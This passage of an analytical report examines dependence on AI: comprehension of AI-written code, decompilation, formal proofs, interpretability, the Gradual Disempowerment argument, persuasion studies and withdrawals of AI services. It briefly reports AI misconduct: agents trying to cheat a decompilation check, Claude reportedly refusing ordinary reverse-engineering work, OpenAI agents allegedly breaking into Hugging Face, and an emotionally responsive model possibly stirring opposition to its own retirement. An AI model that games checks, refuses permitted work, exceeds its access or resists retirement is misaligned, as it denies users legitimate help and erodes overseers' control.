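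All these experiments test what the code's author knows. A business also needs to know whether somebody else could take the code over, and the best evidence on this is more reassuring. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with AI and others did so without it. New participants then built on the results without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped write the original.

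Taken together, the studies suggest that AI-assisted code is not especially hard to read, but that its authors know it less well from the start. Employers have always lost knowledge of their code when its authors changed jobs, but with AI some of that knowledge is missing from the day the code is written.

This reassurance may not extend to current agents, because Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, when a person still wrote or approved most lines. A later study cited by Schieferdecker found 484,606 problems in 304,362 AI-written changes to public software projects. Nearly nine tenths were "code smells", patterns that make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, and about a quarter of all the problems were still there in the latest version. Without the same count for human programmers, nobody can tell whether these figures are bad. The volume of code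 may matter more than its quality, because an office that can read a thousand lines a week cannot keep up with an agent that writes ten thousand.

### Rebuilding software from the finished program

AI also helps people understand software that they previously couldn't. A compiler turns a game's source code into machine code and discards most of the names and comments that made the source readable. In *matching decompilation*, hobbyists write new source code and adjust it until it compiles to exactly the same machine code as the original.

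Volunteers began decompiling the Nintendo game Super Smash Bros. Melee in July 2020 and finished in 2026 with help from OpenAI's Astra model, according to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*. One contributor said that Astra had solved problems in a day that took people months. The work suits AI because a computer can compare each attempt with the original, byte for byte. But that check needs to be protected, since Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* mentions a project on another game where agents tried to cheat the check.

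The same can be done to commercial software. L'ADN's *Jeux vidéo, suite Adobe* describes how one developer published free replacements for seven Adobe products in October 2026, and a copy of Microsoft Office two weeks later. Astra now solves 88 percent of a set of reverse-engineering challenges on the first attempt, while the previous generation solved just over half. The programmer Eric Raymond announced that software secrecy was nearly over, except for patents and for programs that never leave their owner's servers.

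That exception covers much of AI. If the insurance office has the sorting program on its own computers, the manager could have another company's model take it apart and rebuild it within days. She could not do this to the agent, which runs on the supplier's machines, or to any memory the supplier keeps there.

People can also make a working copy of a program without understanding it. Tom's Hardware reports that models without human guidance produce code that compiles correctly but would never pass for the original developers' work. Some quick conversions skip the source code altogether. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* explains that these run at a basic level, but nobody can add features to them.

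The site in that headline is decomp.dev, which Luke Street set up in 2024 to track volunteers' progress. In October 2026, Street announced that it would close because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken". People had been copying unfinished projects and completing them with AI, sometimes against the wishes of those who started them, and racing to release rough versions of the games. In the announcement, quoted at length in GamesRadar's *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*, Street accepts that AI speeds up the work when people guide and review it. But the volunteers had done the work mainly to find out how the games worked. Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* describes the change as less interest in understanding and more in speed.

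This is one founder's account of a hobby, and nobody has counted how many volunteers gave up. But it describes how AI could make each program easier to decipher while leaving fewer people who can read one themselves. The AI users relied on tools that the volunteers had built by hand, and a progress chart no longer motivates anyone when someone with an AI subscription can raise it overnight.

### Proofs in place of readers

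Alternatively, people may not need to read the code. In *formal verification*, someone states a property that a program should have and proves mathematically that it always holds. A small, trusted program called a proof checker then confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. The checker rejects any proof that contains a mistake, so nobody has to trust the AI.

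In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, the components that other programs rely on, would not crash under stated conditions. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, Claude turned the libraries' existing tests into mathematical statements and then wrote the proofs, which a checker called Rocq confirmed. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and wrote a proof for the new version. The guarantees cover only programs that do one thing at a time on one type of processor, and they assume a simplified model of the operating system.

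The proofs are an alternative to human understanding, but only for a limited class of questions. Not crashing means the same thing for a game and a claims system, but paying flood claims correctly has no definite meaning until someone has written down what correct payment is, including the exceptions. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that people have to supply such a specification before an AI can verify anything against it.

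A later experiment shows how much it helps a model to be told what code is meant to do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four programs with 21 known bugs, each breaking a rule the software was meant to follow. When the model had to infer the rules from the code, its best method found 11 of the bugs. The same method found 20 when the researchers stated the rules. A newer model, Mythos 5.2, found 15 without being given the rules, so models are getting better at working out what code is for. It may have remembered some of the bugs from its training, but it also found five of the nine that no model recognised.

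An office that records why each rule exists could therefore recover much more with an AI's help than one that keeps only the code. For example, the office might record that claims from one valley need a second look because the river gauge there is unreliable. An AI given only the code might keep the unexplained exception for the valley's six postcodes forever or remove it as a mistake.

### Reading the model itself

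None of this explains why the agent undervalues floods. Interpretability researchers try to answer such questions by studying the inside of a model. For years they thought individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts, but in October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the company Goodfire, argued that this view was mostly mistaken. For example, one well-known neuron responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata found that it responds to pointed shapes, which both have.

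IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports estimates from an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90 percent of these responses have one main function, 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Cammarata called the audit preliminary, with a technical paper to follow.

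These results are evidence against the claim that models simply become harder to interpret as they become more intelligent. Some of the opacity came from the researchers' tools. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early model, but Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now puts the figure at about 70 percent in a sample of 500. The standard for what counts as readable has also changed, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the increase as a like-for-like improvement.

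Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to know why a model made a decision. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues that a neuron with a harmless meaning can combine with others to form part of a harmful plan. The insurance manager could not work out why an offer was low from a list of neurons that respond to rivers, roofs and repair bills. Even with a perfect explanation of the model, the manager would still have to read the sorting program and the case notes.

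### When only AI can read what AI built

AI can make a program easier to replace while making it harder for the program's owner to stop relying on AI. Suppose the manager wants to replace the sorting program. A team of programmers would charge $400,000 to study it and write a version that her staff could maintain, while a rival supplier's AI agent would rebuild it for $5,000. She takes the cheaper offer and no longer depends on the first supplier. But nobody in the office has read the new program either, so if she ever wants to maintain it without AI, she will still need the programmers and the $400,000. Each cheap rebuild makes that expense harder to justify, and as programmers lose customers, there will be fewer of them to hire.

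People depended on machines to read what machines had made long before AI. Programmers have relied on compilers since the 1950s, and hardly any of them could maintain a large program in machine code. They manage because people can read the source code, which states exactly what the program should do. Dependence on AI would be similar if people kept precise specifications and independent checkers confirmed that the code met them. It would be worse if the only account of what a program does came from the model that wrote it, and nobody using the program could tell whether that account was true.

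AI suppliers may also limit which software their customers can examine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reported complaints in late October 2026 that Claude was refusing such work, including one user's request to analyse an ordinary Windows crash. Anthropic had not confirmed any new rule, and a company could have good reasons for one, such as preventing piracy and break-ins. But if AI is the only practical way to read old software, refusals that are a nuisance today could leave customers unable to understand their own systems, unless another supplier's model or an open model will do the work.

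People can also use AI to recover their understanding of code. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a tool that places short explanations beside newly generated code. Programmers who used it answered 90.2 percent of questions about the code correctly, compared with 65 percent for those who used an ordinary chatbot. With such a tool, the insurance office might train a new employee to maintain the sorting program in weeks. In 1990, the owner of a COBOL system could not have expected to train someone that quickly.

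However, an organisation would have to want its people to understand the code that an agent writes. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the students who used the agent recognised that they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent for future work. A manager under pressure to cut costs has even less reason to pay people to understand a program that an agent already maintains, at least until she needs someone who can tell when the agent is wrong.

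## Whether corrective pressure survives when AI replaces people

The assessors who once judged claims by hand also protected policyholders, though nobody had planned it. If the insurer had told them to undervalue flood claims, some would have argued, and a few might have resigned or gone to a newspaper. The insurer had to take this into account because it could not settle claims without them. An AI agent given the same instruction may carry it out. Policyholders can still complain, change insurer or vote for stricter rules, and the normal-technology view relies on this kind of pressure to correct problems. Some researchers think this pressure would weaken as AI takes over people's work.

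### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees it. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay for it because she also does work that somebody needs.

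The paper then gives two reasons why these systems serve people. People deliberately pressure them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people's labour and thought, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate pressure and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

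| | Deliberate pressure from people | Dependence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Choosing products, boycotts, strikes | Work, and the wages that pay for most purchases |
| State | Votes, protests, court cases | Taxes, soldiers, and officials who can refuse an order |
| Culture | Criticism, teaching, moderation | People to create ideas, believe them and pass them on |

If AI did the work, employers and governments would no longer depend on people for it, and people would lose much of their ability to put deliberate pressure on them. A strike does little harm to an employer who doesn't need the strikers, and a boycott matters less when the boycotters have little money. A government that taxes AI companies and polices its streets with machines risks less by ignoring a protest. The paper compares such a government to oil states, which can listen less to their citizens because they hardly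 need to tax them.

The remaining premises are reasons to expect the loss to spread and get worse. Markets and governments already reward some things that harm people, and AI may be better than people at pursuing those rewards. The three systems also affect one another, so people who lose influence over one will find it harder to keep it over the others. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and that this could plausibly lead to human extinction.

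Much historical evidence supports the claim that governments and employers treat people better when they need them. For example, states that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. The conclusion about extinction is far more speculative, because it requires people to lose nearly all their influence, almost everywhere, and never regain it.

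### Giving up skills before AI replaces them

Some of the dependence on people could disappear before AI can do their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* calls this *anticipatory disinvestment*. When people expect AI to take over a task, they stop paying to train anyone in it.

Suppose training as an insurance assessor costs a student $60,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises her income by $10,000 a year. If she expects the job to last ten years, she gains $40,000. If she expects an AI agent to take it over after five, she loses $10,000, so she studies something else. When enough students make the same choice, the college closes the course. A few years later the insurers can't find assessors, so they buy the AI agent, even if it is worse than the assessors would have been.

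The students' forecast comes true because they acted on it. Anticipatory disinvestment therefore differs from the loss of skill through lack of practice, which begins only after an office adopts the agent. Such disinvestment could also destroy the ability to train replacements, which determines whether a region can recover from a mistake that spread quickly. But Kulveit and colleagues describe the mechanism without measuring it, and a shortage of assessors would raise assessors' pay and attract some students back.

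### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and public opinion can influence one another in ways that harm people as well as protect them. The state might protect people from the economy, and public opinion might restrain the state, but companies can also use their profits to influence both. Tobacco companies, for example, did this for decades to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. If AI companies come to earn a large share of national income, they will have more money to spend on similar campaigns.

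Solving a problem that AI causes in one part of society can create a problem in another. Suppose AI puts most people out of work and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can still meet their needs, but they now rely on the government for everything they buy, and they have less influence over it because it no longer relies on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that protects citizens from manipulative AI by regulating what they read gains power over what they think.

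All of this can happen without an AI system that seeks power. Each insurer buys the agent because it is cheaper, and each government automates its offices because rival governments are doing so. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point more generally, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without anything else gaining it.

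Machines have replaced workers for centuries, but the argument is that this replacement could pass a threshold. An insurer or an army that still needs some people has a reason not to mistreat them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history relied on people, who therefore kept some influence, and that such regimes eventually collapsed if they could not meet basic needs. This limit on mistreatment would disappear only when AI could do nearly all the work. The disempowerment is gradual in the sense that it needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, but its endpoint still requires something close to the strong AGI that the two camps agreed on in their joint statement.

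The paper includes a simple model in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse shortly before it is complete. If the model is right, good wages today are no evidence that the collapse is far away.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that people hardly react in the scenarios described in *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. In his view, both omit restraining feedback, such as organised resistance and differences between countries. He thinks a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition would be unlike any in history.

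His examples begin with the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more resistance of this kind because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Expecting AI to replace people can thus lead to resistance as well as anticipatory disinvestment. A student who believes that AI will take the assessor's job might avoid the training, but she might also campaign for a law requiring a person to decide every claim.

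Countries would probably differ too. According to Jedlička, the European Union has a tradition of workers' rights and market regulation, China's Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, and the United States takes a largely voluntary approach. If one of them kept people in charge of important work, the disempowerment would not be global, and the others would have an example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that such a country might fall behind its rivals and abandon the policy, but they don't show that it would.

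Jedlička's criticism better explains how people might stop the process early than whether they could reverse it later, because most resistance works only while the people resisting are needed. The Hollywood writers won some protections because the studios had no other good source of scripts, while the Luddites, whom employers could replace, lost. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the threshold, strikes would work until shortly before it and then stop working.

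Conflict could also entrench AI. Jedlička expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists" to form among people whose jobs, investments or personal attachments depend on AI, much as users who were fond of GPT-4o campaigned to get it back. Such a bloc would fight attempts to withdraw AI, so reversal would meet active resistance, though entirely from people. He also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, that societies have no guarantee of correcting themselves in time, and that the gradual scenario might play out for a long time before anyone rebelled. His paper widens the range of plausible futures but gives no way to tell which is likely.

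### Is poorly controlled AI bad for business?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth using. They predict that as AI takes over more tasks, a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what it should do and supervising it, just as factory workers came to monitor machines instead of doing the work by hand. If so, companies would still need people, and the dependence that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes would survive in a new form.

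Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from the self-driving car industry. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence to operate in California and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving division. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped cause these differences in commercial success, but four companies, including Tesla, are a small sample.

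Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. Companies neglected the harms of their recommendation algorithms, competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on those algorithms more, and regulators were slow to act. They explain the contrast mainly by how easily people can trace a harm to its source. Everybody knows which company made a car that hits someone, but even researchers disagree about whether social media is responsible when a teenager becomes depressed. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media.

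Market pressure gives a company reason to fix errors that harm the company itself, but not many of those that harm only its customers. If an AI insurance agent sends a cheque to the wrong address, the customer complains and the manager fixes the fault. If it values every flood claim 5 percent too low, few customers will find out, and the insurer makes money from the mistake.

The companies described in *Gradual Disempowerment* may have excellent control of their AI, but they have fewer reasons to make it do what the public wants. The business case for control therefore addresses accidents, but only partly addresses disempowerment. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They list concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the risks that become most important if AI is a normal technology, and they want governments to address these risks.

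### People who hand over their judgement

Deliberate pressure might weaken first in individuals, since a person who lets an AI form her opinions is less able to object to it. The best data on how often something like this happens come from Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, which also looked at approval ratings. Two of the study's four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

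They count a person as disempowered if her beliefs about her situation are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, an assistant that fails to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, while one that confirms a user's delusion about a government plot counts as severe. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale.

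| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Signs of a severely vulnerable user | about 1 in 300 |

The rates were much higher on some subjects. Counting moderate cases as well, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential to disempower the user, compared with about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and under 1 percent for software. In one common pattern, people asked what to write to a partner and sent the answer word for word. Some regretted it immediately, including one who wrote "it wasn't me".

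Serious cases are rare, but at a hundred million conversations a day, the rate of severe distortion would mean 76,000 cases a day. Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. They can't say whether the models changed, the users changed, or different people began to leave ratings. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

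This study measures something different from what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts. It looks at single conversations, so it can't follow a person who becomes more reliant over several years. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. An assessor who can no longer judge a claim would usually not count, nor would a worker whose employer no longer needs her. Sharma and colleagues conjecture that the two kinds of disempowerment could be connected, because people working with AI might outcompete people working alone and produce work that reflects human values less well.

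### Can AI talk people out of objecting?

Votes are a check on governments and companies only if voters make up their own minds. AI could weaken that check without replacing any workers if it were much better than people at persuasion. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own self-interest. They specified self-interest because earlier tests had asked people only to change an opinion or give a small bonus to charity, which many do willingly.

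*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a much harder test of persuasion in general. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose their issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

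The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. The gap closed only when the AI was made to write as briefly and slowly as a person, with about 50 words a message instead of nearly 300. Without these limits, it made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, compared with 12 under them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of a conversation's persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false.

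In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser who had prepared for the task. The fundraisers increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence and the AI by 21.

These results weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, which was that trained people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. They don't refute the prediction itself, because giving away part of a pound is the kind of test that Narayanan and Kapoor had called uninformative, and nobody in the experiments harmed themselves. Part of the AI's advantage is speed, and a debater with a tool for drafting replies might keep up. But a political campaign using AI would have that speed and could talk to millions of voters at once.

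The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

Persuasion is also weaker when people haven't agreed to a debate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a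 chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI persuasion works outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies have reason to use it.

People can also resist a chatbot's influence better when they know it is trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A simpler label made little difference.

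So far, AI does not seem persuasive enough to stop the public from objecting. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election if one company's assistant produced it across a whole country, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will produce arguments for. That would be a reason to worry more about the supplier than about AI's effect on how independently people think.

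### The share of income that goes to workers

The *labour share*, the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is the best available measure of whether the economy still needs people. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

The fall in the US labor share looks like what *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, but most of it happened before generative AI could have caused it. According to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026), the share was 63.9 percent in early 2000. Fortune (2026) reported 53.8 percent for the third quarter of 2025. The share fell by about 0.4 points a year over those 25 years, and by 0.8 points in the year after that. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions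 and to companies moving factory jobs abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause.

One year of decline at double the usual pace is weak evidence of a change, especially as the Bureau revises its figures. For the second quarter of 2026, Daily Sabah reported a share of 52.9 percent and Popular Information reported 52.8. Both are below the third quarter's record low, so the Bureau must have since raised its second-quarter figure. Even if the share kept falling by 0.8 points a year, it would take more than 60 years to reach zero.

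Other figures suggest that employers still need people. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in that quarter while hours worked grew 0.1 percent, so companies were producing more without cutting labour. Hourly pay rose 1 percent over the year after inflation, layoffs hardly changed, and more workers quit, which people tend to do when they expect to find another job.

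These numbers fit the normal-technology view, but they don't rule out the alternative if wages rise until shortly before they collapse. The labour share also measures only how companies divide their income, not whether they could manage without their workers. If a union weakens, the share can fall even though the company needs its staff as much as ever. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of output separately.

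### The states that sued OpenAI

Governments are still putting pressure on AI companies. Eight American state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* in Tech Policy Press. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. In November the Los Angeles Times reported that California had also sued, over an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

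No court has yet decided these cases, so they show that officials are willing to act, but not that they will succeed. California's suit is the most relevant to the argument about dependence, because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state collects a good deal of income tax from people who work for AI companies or own shares in them. If governments were lenient toward the industries that fund them, California would be among the first.

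But courts handle the kind of harm in these lawsuits well. A saved conversation shows what a chatbot wrote to a particular person, so these harms are more like a car crash than the effects of a social media feed. An assessor whose profession slowly disappeared would have nobody to sue, because no insurer would have broken the law by buying an AI agent or hiring fewer trainees.

### Power without work

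*Gradual Disempowerment* claims that people could not keep up deliberate pressure once nobody depended on their work. The argument that AI's entrenchment is different in kind depends on this claim. If people could keep up that pressure, mass unemployment would be a serious but ordinary problem, and voters could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing out the money, or by bringing people back into particular jobs. The rest of the paper describes lobbying, inequality and manipulation, all of which democracies have faced before.

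Some groups hold power without working. Pensioners produce little of what a country sells, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil in 1969 and remained one after the oil made it rich, and many undemocratic oil states were never democracies. This suggests that institutions can outlast the economic need that helped to create them.

These cases are only partly reassuring, because the government in each still depends on people who work. Norway taxes its workers heavily, and people staff its ministries, courts and police. Pensioners have working children and neighbours who expect to grow old themselves. No country has tried to maintain a democracy in which the government needs almost no one's labour or taxes, so we can't tell from history whether votes alone would be enough to preserve it. A law that depends on voters' goodwill and officials'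 habits might last for generations or fail in the first serious crisis.

Current data do not show whether corrective pressure survives when AI replaces people, because they come from a period when the economy and the state still needed people. In that period, American employers spent more than half of their output on workers, chatbots seldom distorted people's judgement severely, and elected officials were willing to take a leading AI company to court. Workers who want a legal guarantee, such as a requirement that a person decide every claim or a public share in AI profits, would therefore do best to demand it while a strike can still stop the work.

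## What happened when AI was withdrawn

Some attempts at correction have taken AI away from people who already used it. A regulator, several suppliers and the American government have done this, and technical failures do it for a few hours at a time. These withdrawals are the most direct evidence on whether people can go back, because they show what people did without AI, not just what they expected to do.

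### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. The ban ended on 28 April, after OpenAI answered the authority's objections. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, so few people can have reorganised their work around it.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect on programmers using GitHub, a website that stores code and records who changed it. It reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That figure counts only releases, which are finished versions published for others to install, and only those by people who listed an employer or other organisation. A typical user published a release on about one day in forty. Broader measures of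 the same people's activity did not clearly fall.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared programmers in Italy with those in three other countries, over 36,000 in all, during the first four working days of the ban. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians were about a third less likely to close an issue (a reported bug or request) on a given day. Less experienced programmers became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two days. ChatGPT may have been slowing them down with its mistakes or distracting them. But the study counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which is a rough measure.

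*Beyond Code* (2025) covers all four weeks of Italy's ChatGPT ban and finds a modest loss of output. Compared with similar programmers in France and Portugal, Italian programmers produced 6.4 percent less during the ban and returned to their earlier level afterwards. The shortfall was 8 percent in the first week, almost nothing in the third and 7 percent in the fourth, so they did not steadily adapt. They also took up about 8 percent fewer new programming languages. This result is less certain, but if it is right, ChatGPT had been helping some of them to learn.

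The studies differ on whether Italians could use rival chatbots during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Bard as available, while *Beyond Code* says both launched in Europe after the ban. Either way, programmers could still pay for GitHub Copilot. Many people also got around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, jumped within days, and so did use of the anonymity network Tor. A ban that people could not evade would probably have been more disruptive.

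### Outages and shorter suspensions

When an AI service fails, all its users lose access at once, without choosing to. *AIDA* (2026) records such failures at several AI companies and uses them to study traders on the Ethereum blockchain who make money from the order in which transactions are processed. On days when an AI service was down for several hours, far fewer of these traders released new trading programs, but releases recovered within days. The programs already in use kept trading throughout.

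AI outages therefore disrupt writing software more than using it. An office could get through a short trial without AI and still be unable to maintain the programs its AI agent had written.

Investors also react to outages within hours. The accounting researcher Lin Pengkai, whose work Chong describes for Singapore Management University, used ChatGPT outages to study share trading. Trading volume fell while ChatGPT was down, and it fell more for companies that had just published news. Investors had evidently been using the chatbot to make sense of the news, although they could have waited until it came back.

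Few outages last long enough for people to change how they work. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid language models for four working days. The participants managed partly by postponing some tasks until the study was over, abandoning others and lowering their standards for the rest. One participant, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided they did not have to be perfect.

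When AI is withdrawn, people may accept a lower standard of work, which makes it harder to measure how well they can manage without it. An insurer that settled every claim without its AI agent might seem to have coped, even if its letters were worse and nobody had checked for fraud.

The four days also had benefits. Some participants had avoided asking colleagues for help for fear of being a nuisance, and two found people more helpful than the model. Others understood their work better or felt it was more their own. But participants did not think they could give up AI permanently while everyone else kept it. One said a person who doesn't use it is "the only one losing out". The insurers who had promised same-day answers were in the same position, and four days without AI did not change that.

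In a longer suspension, an American export control directive left every customer without the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from 12 June to 1 July 2026, but other models remained available. The strongest of these scored 10.8 points lower on a standard programming test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment, tracking how often projects accepted code changes from Fable 5 users before, during and after it, and comparing this with the rate for developers who had never used the model. If the paper's title is a fair summary, losing the best model does little harm to programmers who still have the second best, though the suspension could not show how they would manage without any model.

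### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI met much more resistance when it retired a model that people liked. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Users protested under the tag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), these users had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as cold and robotic. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again in February 2026.

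The protesters objected for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts and finds personal attachment in about 27 percent. Others had built their work around GPT-4o and lost it without notice, which one called "a huge blow to business". Paying customers also objected that they could no longer choose their model. Only some of these posts fit the explanation in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, which treats the protest as grief at losing a familiar model.

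The campaign later became more political. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts about 57,000 posts by theme. Roughly 11 percent were about collective action and nearly 10 percent about users' rights and the governance of AI. Others discussed how much notice a company should give before it retires a model and whether it must have a suitable replacement ready. A company could meet many of these demands without keeping every old model forever.

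Users actively resisted GPT-4o's withdrawal, and their protest won it about six more months. The model may have contributed to the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its retirement. A model could have this effect without having a goal of staying in use. But nobody has shown that this effect is why GPT-4o's users campaigned, and people have also campaigned to save soft drinks and television programmes.

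### Removing Claude from the US government

The American government's break with Anthropic was a harder test, because the Pentagon had built the company's models into systems it was using in a war. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

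Some civilian agencies acted almost at once. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that an official at the Department of Health and Human Services emailed staff to say the department would disable Claude and preserve their history. The department had given Claude to all its employees only in December, under a deal that charged each agency $1 for a year. Vendors often use very low prices to tie customers in, but this one had not made Claude hard to switch off after less than three months.

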